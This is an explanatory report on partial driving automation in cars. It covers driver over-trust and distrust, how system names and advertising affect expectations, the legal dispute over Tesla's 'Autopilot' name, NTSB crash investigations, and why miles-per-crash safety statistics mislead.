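Banks and colleagues ask what aviation could learn from cars. They see cars moving towards "shared control", in which a person and a machine work on a task together, and think pilots might benefit from it too.

They use "shared control" broadly, counting Tesla's Autopilot as an example partly because it can block a lane change that it classes as unsafe. De Winter and colleagues follow a stricter definition from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work, in which people share control with a computer when both work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they do so at different times. By this definition, a car shares control if it adds a guiding force to the wheel while the driver steers, but trades control if it steers by itself until the driver takes over, even if the driver is supposed to be watching.

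The distinction matters here because long periods of monitoring and sudden takeovers come mainly from trading. De Winter and colleagues disagree about which is better for cars. One defends sharing because it keeps the driver involved, while another thinks trading is safer. They agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. An airliner's surroundings are very simple during cruise, which may be why handing the controls to an autopilot suits a long flight better than a drive across town.

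### Chauffeurs, horses and pupils

Other comparisons fit some cars better than the one with pilots. One way to test each comparison is to imagine that the car has not detected a stationary lorry ahead.

A passenger with a chauffeur does not watch the road and is not blamed for a crash. The comparison fits a driverless taxi well. It partly fits conditional automation, if the chauffeur may ask the passenger to take the wheel at ten seconds' notice. It is dangerously wrong for partial automation, although Banks and colleagues say that the traditional view of car automation treated the driver as a passenger.

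The comparison with a rider and horse comes from aviation research. In 2003 Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed the "H-metaphor", which *The Human Side of Automation* recommends. A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct every turn, or loosen them and let the horse follow the path. Either way, the rider feels what the horse is doing through the reins and saddle. Norman wants cars to work similarly, with the driver deciding where to turn and how fast to go, and the car working out the exact steering and braking. The comparison captures shared control well, because the rider never has to take over suddenly after doing nothing. But a horse would see a lorry and refuse to run into it, while a car with partial automation may do neither. A rider also gets to know a horse over years, whereas a software update can change a car's behaviour overnight.

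A driver using partial automation is most like a driving instructor with a pupil. The instructor sits in the same traffic, has the same few seconds to react, and must brake if the pupil has not noticed a lorry. Instructors manage this partly by watching the pupil. They can see whether the pupil has looked at the lorry, and can ask, but a driver often cannot tell what the car has detected. Instructors also have training, often their own brake pedal, and lessons that end after an hour or two. Above all, learners make mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert, while a very reliable system may drive well for months and then fail to brake without warning.

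## Why do drivers trust partial automation more than it deserves?

Drivers watch a partial system handle easy driving for thousands of miles and conclude that it drives well. They rarely see it in a situation it cannot handle, and the car gives them few clues about what those situations are. Product names and advertising can create the same belief before the first trip. Paying attention does not always correct the mistake, because a driver can look straight at a hazard and wait for the car to respond.

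### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude. A person trusts a machine if they expect it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as leaving the steering to the car. A person can have one without the other. For example, a driver may trust lane centring but not bother to switch it on for a short trip.

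Drivers can't predict how a car's software will respond to every situation, so they rely on a general sense of how dependable it is. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual abilities. Over-trust is trust that exceeds those abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. Misuse in this sense need not be deliberate. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew kept trusting a malfunctioning navigation system until the ship ran aground, far off course. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without considering how people will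 then perform, which can encourage misuse or disuse.

A driver with one general opinion of a car will trust it too much at its weakest tasks, even if that opinion is fair on average. The same system may be excellent at staying in its lane and poor at detecting a stationary lorry, or reliable at noon and unreliable when the sun is low. Lee and See call trust specific when it varies with such differences between functions and between moments.

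Drivers' excessive trust does not seem to come from a trusting temperament. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of an automatic system's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

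Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, separated over-trust from inattention more clearly than most researchers. They recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation, and put them in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. On a test track, it followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The car in front then swerved, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which the driver had about three seconds to avoid. The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a bend, about 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

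In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself this time, so nobody hit anything. Only six drivers steered, and only one did so before the car braked.

For the other 76 drivers, the researchers tried to prevent inattention. The car now warned anyone who looked away for too long, and it also reminded some drivers to hold the wheel. It did not brake for the obstacle.

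| Instruction | Reminders | Hit the rubbish bag | Hit the inflatable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 5 of 16 | Not tested |
| Half-hour lesson | Watch the road | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Half-hour lesson | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed. Five drivers who had read the manual hit the bag, and all five were looking ahead for the last five seconds beforehand. Of the nine who crashed after getting reminders to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it. The lesson had explained that the system did not detect objects on the road, and it had included a video of a driver having to brake or steer round one.

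The drivers mostly said they had not acted because they expected the car to act. One had been about to steer round the bag but thought the car would. After the lesson, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some said they had trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance well and had felt safe. One said it had braked for the car in front throughout the drive.

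Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because drivers gave the ratings afterwards, when those who had hit an obstacle might have cited trust as an excuse. Even among drivers who took the lesson, 38 per cent of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash.

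The crash rate of 28 per cent is also a poor forecast for real roads, because everyone knew they were in a study, staff were sitting in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. The groups were too small to show whether the lesson helped a little. But the experiment shows that some people see an obstacle, have their hands on the wheel, and still don't act in time because they are waiting for the car to react.

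### Learning from easy miles

Lee and See divide the evidence behind trust into three kinds: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works), and purpose (what its designers built it to do). Private drivers have plenty of evidence about performance, but most of it comes from situations the system handles well.

Even a long record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. A driver who covers 10,000 miles without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails less often than about once every 3,300 miles. A system that failed that often would still be dangerous to leave unsupervised, but it may feel perfect to a driver who has used it for a year without trouble.

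The rule also works only if future miles resemble past ones. Ten thousand miles behind moving traffic are little evidence of how a car will respond to a stationary lorry. The driver who trusted Volvo's car because it had always braked for the vehicle ahead was treating braking for moving traffic and braking for a stationary vehicle as the same task.

Smooth handling encourages the same mistake. When a person drives smoothly, we can reasonably expect them to notice a ladder in the road, because the same person is steering and watching for hazards. With a partial system, steady steering doesn't show that the car can recognise hazards. The driver constantly feels how the car steers but has no such feedback about what it has failed to detect.

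Drivers may still trust the system too much after seeing it fail once. In the Volvo experiment with the two-page manual, the car drifted into the next lane after about 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. A quarter of an hour later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have regained their trust in the meantime, or that learning about one kind of failure did not prepare them for another.

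### Limits that drivers cannot see

Some cars display what their sensors have detected, which should help drivers learn how the system works. IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019) describes a test of one such display, from a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said whether the adaptive cruise control and lane centring were active and, if not, why. Half had first learned what the icons meant.

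Nearly all the volunteers could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead or changed speed. Most, whether trained or not, could not explain what was happening when the vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect. Most untrained volunteers also struggled to notice that lane centring was inactive, which the car showed by turning a green steering-wheel icon grey. Training helped volunteers notice this, but many trained volunteers still couldn't say why the system had stopped steering.

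This matters because the display shows the least when the driver has the most to do. If the icon for the vehicle ahead disappears as that vehicle goes over a hill, the driver has to be ready to brake, but the missing icon is the only warning. A driver who has learned to check the display only when something appears on it will miss that warning.

Software updates make a system's limits harder to learn. In a trial of the Volvo S90 by IIHS and MIT, an update improved the lane centring partway through. Volunteers who drove the car before the update used Pilot Assist for 11 per cent of their motorway miles, compared with 20 per cent for those who drove it afterwards. The two groups were different people, so the update may not explain all of the increase, and using a better system more is not a mistake in itself. But drivers who find that an update has fixed a familiar fault may wrongly assume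 that it has fixed others too. An update can also introduce a new fault on a road where the car used to behave well.

### What owners think they know

Drivers' confidence that they understand a system is a poor guide to how well they understand it. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 American drivers about adaptive cruise control and lane centring. People who had bought their car new were more confident than used-car buyers that they understood both systems. When tested, the two groups did equally well, and both had a "moderate but incomplete" understanding.

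Almost three-quarters of buyers had tried to learn about their car's adaptive cruise control, mostly by driving with it or reading the owner's manual. Learning by driving teaches people which buttons to press and how the car behaves on an ordinary day, but it is a very slow way to find out about rare failures. Few people who rented or borrowed a car had heard anything about the systems from whoever handed it over, though most of those whose car had the systems used them.

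An earlier quiz of 4,000 car owners, run by MIT and the market-research firm J.D. Power in 2021, had a more alarming result. Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021) reports that most thought driver assistance was enough to make a car "fully automated". Some of that may be confusion about words, since a person can use "self-driving" loosely and still watch the road.

Drivers' trust in partial automation is also rising. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on annual surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who watched a video explaining the levels before they answered. Over those years, drivers became more likely to trust Level 2 automation to reduce crashes and less worried about every risk in the survey. In 2025, 44 per cent were very or extremely concerned about relying on it too much, and 25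 per cent about being confused by it. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell between 2019 and 2025.

These figures show that people can hold different opinions of different levels of automation once someone has explained the levels to them. They do not prove that over-trust is growing, because the systems also improved, and drivers should trust a better system more. In a survey covered by Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport experts ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as the biggest risks to road safety, ahead of mechanical problems. The ranking reflects experts' concerns and does not measure how many crashes misuse causes.

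### Names and advertisements

A buyer who has never used a system can judge it only by its purpose, which they learn partly from its name. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested how much a name alone conveys. In a 2018 telephone survey, interviewers asked 2,005 American drivers what would be safe to do while using systems called Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus or ProPilot Assist. Each driver heard two of the names, with no brand or description.

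Forty-eight per cent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for any other name. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with "Autopilot", compared with 3 per cent for the other names, according to IIHS. Slides in IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) show smaller differences for milder behaviour. For both "Autopilot" and "Super Cruise", 37 per cent thought drivers could move a foot away from the pedals.

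The survey is good evidence that a name changes what people expect. It is weaker evidence about what owners expect, because they also have a manual, warnings on a screen and experience of the car. Autopilot was already famous by 2018, so some people were probably recalling news stories rather than interpreting the name. Names can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not think that was safe.

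IIHS later surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving:

| System | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

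A system's design and advertising seem able to create as much over-trust as its name. If the name were the main cause, Autopilot should have ranked first for over-trust, and it did not. Super Cruise has a milder name, but it allowed hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, and its name includes the word "assist".

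The owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and Autopilot owners tended to be younger. Both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT owners were evenly split between men and women. Alexandra Mueller and her colleagues caution in their study, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, that such differences limit how far the results apply to other drivers. People who want a car to drive itself may also choose the brand that seems to promise it.

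Thatcham Research, the British insurers' research centre, commissioned a study with the safety-testing bodies Euro NCAP and Global NCAP. Its research director, Matthew Avery, then blamed some carmakers in Just Auto for designing and marketing cars "in such a way that drivers believe they can relinquish control". He also complained that some systems did too much for the driver, a problem that renaming them would not fix.

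### The legal fight over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Courts and regulators have focused on names and advertisements, which are easier to prohibit than the smooth driving that also leads people to trust the system. In July 2020, a regional court in Munich ruled that Tesla's German advertising was misleading because "Autopilot" and related phrases gave buyers the impression that the car could drive without human intervention. An association that polices unfair competition had brought the case, and the ruling was subject to appeal.

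California's case went further, because it threatened Tesla's right to sell cars there. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. It described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not do. The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

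After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found that both original names were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "Autopilot" was part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December, the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

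Tesla had argued that the DMV knew about the names for years without objecting, that the law protected them as free speech, and that the company told drivers to supervise the car. After the decision, it said that no customer had complained. That point is weak, because someone who believes an advertisement has no reason to complain until the car fails to perform as advertised. The argument about instructions is better. Tesla's manual did call Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", as IIHS acknowledged in 2019, and Teoh's survey left such instructions out. But the instructions were not enough, since 42 per cent of regular Autopilot users were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving.

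Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing by 17 February 2026 and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek reports that Tesla had already ended Autopilot as a product throughout the United States in January.

Tesla still uses the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in California, and the DMV accepted it because it mentions supervision. But the name is an odd instruction to drivers, since "Full Self-Driving" describes a car that needs no driver and "Supervised" means that the driver must keep watching. Teoh's survey did not include this name, so its results don't show how many people notice the word in brackets.

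In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". It also told them not to test unfinished features on customers through software updates without approval. The second instruction may matter more for keeping drivers' trust in line with what the system can do, because a driver can ignore a slogan after a month with the car but cannot easily keep up with changes in how it behaves.

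### When drivers trust too little

Some drivers trust the technology too little and switch off equipment that would help them. One in five drivers turns off safety technology, according to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026). Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common reason people don't use automation, and argued that designers often forget how rare the danger is.

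Suppose a driver faces a real emergency once every 50,000 miles, and a collision warning catches every one. If it also goes off needlessly once every 1,000 miles, the driver will hear about fifty false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false alarms to one every 5,000 miles still leaves ten for each emergency. The designer can make the warning less sensitive, but it will then miss some emergencies. A driver who switches it off is responding sensibly to the alarms they have heard, but will have no warning in a real emergency.

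Trust that depends on a single kind of evidence can also collapse quickly, as Lee and See note. A driver who trusts lane centring only because it has never gone wrong may stop using it after one fright at a motorway exit. A driver who already knew that it can fail at exits would have a reason to switch it off there and keep using it elsewhere.

It is harder to say when drivers are wrong to leave partial automation off. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites several studies in which drivers often switched Level 2 systems off or stopped using them, and suggests distrust, a sense of danger, driving style and difficulty of use as possible reasons. In the IIHS and MIT trial, some people never used the systems at all. This counts as disuse only if the system would have made their driving safer or easier. Automatic emergency braking works without the driver's supervision, so a driver who switches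 it off clearly loses some protection. A driver who dislikes supervising lane centring and steers by hand instead may have judged both the car and themselves correctly.

Drivers don't always switch the system off because they distrust it. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe switching it off by accident when they turned the wheel slightly to prove they were holding it and so keep the system on. One said this was "very hard" to avoid. A researcher who counts only how often drivers switch the system off would mistake these accidents for distrust.

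## What do crashes and safety statistics show?

In the best-documented crashes, the person behind the wheel usually had several seconds to brake or steer and did neither. That fits the experiments on inattention and over-trust. But we cannot tell from crash investigations how often such crashes happen, or whether partial automation causes more of them than it prevents. Those questions require statistics, and the published figures for partial automation are poor.

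Most of the detail about crashes comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It names a "probable cause" for each crash it investigates, but its rules forbid it to assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

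According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the drivers of the Tesla and the lorry could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver had less warning than that, because the lorry posed no threat until it began to turn. He still never braked, and his last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash.

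The car did not detect the lorry. Its emergency braking could recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, but Tesla had not designed it for traffic crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds and had displayed seven reminders to hold it. In the manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, yet the car let him use it on a road with ordinary junctions.

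The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car driver for inattention because he relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. NHTSA had examined the same models for defects and found none. It had checked whether the systems performed as designed, while the NTSB also considered whether the design suited its users.

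### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was approaching a left-hand exit from a motorway in Mountain View, California. It steered into the paved area between the diverging lanes and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died of his injuries.

The NTSB's preliminary report, published in June 2018, said the car began steering left seven seconds before the crash. It sped up in the last three seconds because it was no longer following another vehicle. It gave no warning, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The NTSB concluded that he was probably playing a game on his phone, although documents it released in 2020 show he had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before.

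This time, the NTSB listed Autopilot's steering error first in the probable cause, followed by the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the system. It also criticised Tesla for judging drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the wheel. A working crash cushion in front of the barrier would most likely have saved the driver's life, but a collision had wrecked it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it.

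### Tempe, 2018

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an automated driving system, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and could not predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software's designers had not accounted for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

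Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the operator to step in. But it had not designed the system to alert her, according to preliminary findings quoted by Torque News. Police said the operator had been watching a television programme. She braked about a second after the car hit the woman, Streetsblog USA reports.

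In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The agency also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months before the crash, so there was no colleague in the car who might have noticed that she was distracted.

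### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

In the San Antonio crash, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit stretch of motorway. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a car ahead had changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for a total of about one second at most. The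 monitoring software still classed him as attentive because a 0.2-second glance was enough to reset its timer.

Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, so drivers had no easy way to find out about it. The separate emergency braking system did not respond to the Honda either.

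In Philadelphia, a driver had apparently stopped to help a broken-down car in the left lane of a motorway at about 3 a.m. A Ford hit the stopped cars, killing both of their drivers. It was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At that speed, the Ford's driver could have seen the stopped cars for about 5 seconds before the crash, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit. A camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her, so the monitoring system classified her as watching the road.

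The NTSB named over-reliance on the automation as a probable cause of both crashes, along with alcohol in the Philadelphia crash. It also criticised Ford for allowing such speeds in roadworks. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. As with the Williston crash, the absence of defects does not rule out a poor design. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open when the NTSB published its findings, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

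| Crash | Time available | What the person was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Up to 10.4 s | Unknown, but not braking or steering |
| Mountain View | About 7 s from the first steering error | Probably playing a phone game |
| Tempe | 5.6 s from detection by the sensors | Looking at a phone |
| San Antonio | About 12 s | Mostly looking at the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia | About 5 s | Probably using a phone, after drinking |

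These times are not strictly comparable, since some are measured from when a hazard came into view and others from when the car detected it or went wrong. But all are longer than the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds in experiments, and quicker reflexes would not have helped drivers who were not looking. The NTSB picks serious crashes to investigate, so the table leaves out occasions when a driver looked up and braked in time.

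### NHTSA's crash reviews

NHTSA has examined a much larger set. It opened a defect inquiry in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had run into stopped emergency vehicles, and went on to review 956 crashes. It set about half aside, because it lacked enough data or because something else explained the crash. It sorted the other 467 into three groups, according to its closing report of April 2024:

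- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

In the 111 accidental switch-offs, drivers seem to have believed the car was still steering, which would be mode confusion on a large scale. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

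NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to add stronger software reminders. NHTSA has since questioned whether the remedy worked.

An inquiry that began in October 2025 covers 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving and focuses more on what the car does than on what the driver does, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reports 58 incidents in which the cars reportedly broke traffic laws, with nearly two dozen injuries. A driver supervising the system may have very little time to correct such an error. If a car usually stops at red lights, its driver may not realise it is about to run one until it reaches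 the line.

NHTSA opened that inquiry as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and news reports in June and July 2026 mentioned no move to the next stage and no recall. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a separate investigation of 3.2 million Teslas to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. That investigation concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system failed to alert the driver.

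### Katy, 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and went through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving system had been on. He also told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

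Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had pushed the accelerator to the floor and held it there even after the impact. According to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), investigators had not yet verified his account. The driver and the company each had an interest in blaming the other.

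The preliminary report, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), came out on 15 July and supported Tesla on the main point. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver had been right that the system was engaged, but pressing the accelerator in a Tesla doesn't switch the system off, so it can be on while the driver controls the speed.

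Some coverage then overstated the driver's role. The headline on Condon's article described the car as steered by a human, and The Next Web wrote that the NTSB had found the driver to be the cause. The agency had reported only the accelerator override. It had not explained why he pressed the pedal or determined a probable cause.

After an earlier crash in Texas, a mistaken first account influenced news coverage for weeks. In April 2021, a Tesla hit a tree and burned, killing two men, and local officials said that nobody had been driving. Weeks later, investigators had footage of the owner getting into the driver's seat. The Star's *Tesla owner in fiery Texas crash was initially driving car* (2021) reported this but still left open when he had moved to the back. In its final report in 2023, the NTSB concluded that he had been at the wheel when the car crashed.

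The same ambiguity affects the official data. American carmakers must report a serious crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This rule stops carmakers from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment. A crash like the one in Katy can also count as a driver-assistance crash under this rule, whatever its cause turns out to be.

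### Why miles per crash mislead

The most common safety statistic is the average distance driven between crashes. It seems to allow for how much people drive, but it can make a dangerous system look safe. In this invented example, drivers cover 100 million miles by hand and 100 million with a partial system:

| | Motorway | City | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 crashes in 20 million miles | 200 crashes in 80 million miles | 210 crashes |
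| With the system | 60 crashes in 90 million miles | 30 crashes in 10 million miles | 90 crashes |

Drivers crash more often with the system than when driving manually, both on motorways (once every 1.5 million miles rather than every 2 million) and in the city (once every 333,000 miles rather than every 400,000). Yet across all roads, the system has fewer than half as many crashes per mile as manual driving, because drivers use it mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

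Now suppose that one crash in five sets off an airbag, and that the maker counts only those crashes for its own system but every crash for manual driving. The system's total then falls from 90 to 18, and the maker can advertise it as nearly twelve times as safe as a human driver.

Drivers' ages also distort the comparison. Teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged people, who buy more new cars. New cars also have equipment such as automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not the car is steering itself. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the system, on the same roads, with similar drivers and the same definition of a crash.

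Even then, the statistics would be biased in the system's favor. Drivers tend to take over when the road gets difficult, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. And when a driver catches the system's mistake, that mile still counts as a safe one for the system.

Comparing makers by their reported crashes is no better. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. NTSB doubts that the difference lies mainly in the cars. Companies that find out about more of their crashes also report more, which makes them seem more dangerous. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, from investigators.

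### Tesla's claim and the insurers' findings

Elon Musk and other Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes a Reuters investigation from May 2026 that found two of the errors above in Tesla's comparison. Tesla counted only crashes in which airbags deployed for its own cars, but used the rate of all crashes, including minor ones, for the country as a whole. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older.

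In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a letter whether it had evaluated the claim or requested the data behind it. They also wanted stricter crash reporting. The question about data is the important one, because outsiders cannot tell from a bad comparison whether the system is dangerous. Tesla had told Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives, a figure that assumed every vehicle in America was a Tesla using it.

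Insurance researchers have come closer to a fair test. A 2024 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, she found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate, according to the NTSB. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's data arm, found a similar result using insurance claims. Earlier research had found that collision warnings and emergency braking prevent crashes, so the benefit seems to come from momentary help rather than continuous steering.

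This is the best available evidence on the question, but it does not prove that partial automation has no effect. The researchers compared cars from model years 2013 to 2019 by whether they had the system, not by whether it was on. Suppose that drivers use a system for a fifth of their miles and that it prevents a quarter of the crashes in those miles. If crashes were spread evenly, the car's overall crash rate would fall by only 5 per cent. A study could easily miss a fall or a rise of that size. The findings do rule out anything like a tenfold improvement across all driving in such cars.

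### Driverless taxis

The published results for driverless taxis are much better. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless service with human driving on streets in the same cities. The taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 88 per cent fewer liability claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury over 25.3 million miles. The advantage was nearly as large against recent car models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

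Waymo was involved in both studies, and it chooses where its taxis run. But the studies' comparisons match location and crash type far better than Tesla's does. They are also easier to interpret because nobody in the car is there to catch mistakes, so the crash rate measures the automated system and its remote support. A supervised car's crash rate also depends on the driver.

The mileage is still too small to show much about deaths. At the usual American rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied. The results also don't cover freeways, and they have limited relevance to partial automation, which uses different equipment and depends on its driver.

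### Who takes the blame?

Prosecutors have mainly charged the person in the driver's seat. They decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver in the Philadelphia crash is charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the court had not set a trial date. Prosecutors have charged the Katy driver with manslaughter, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026), and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla.

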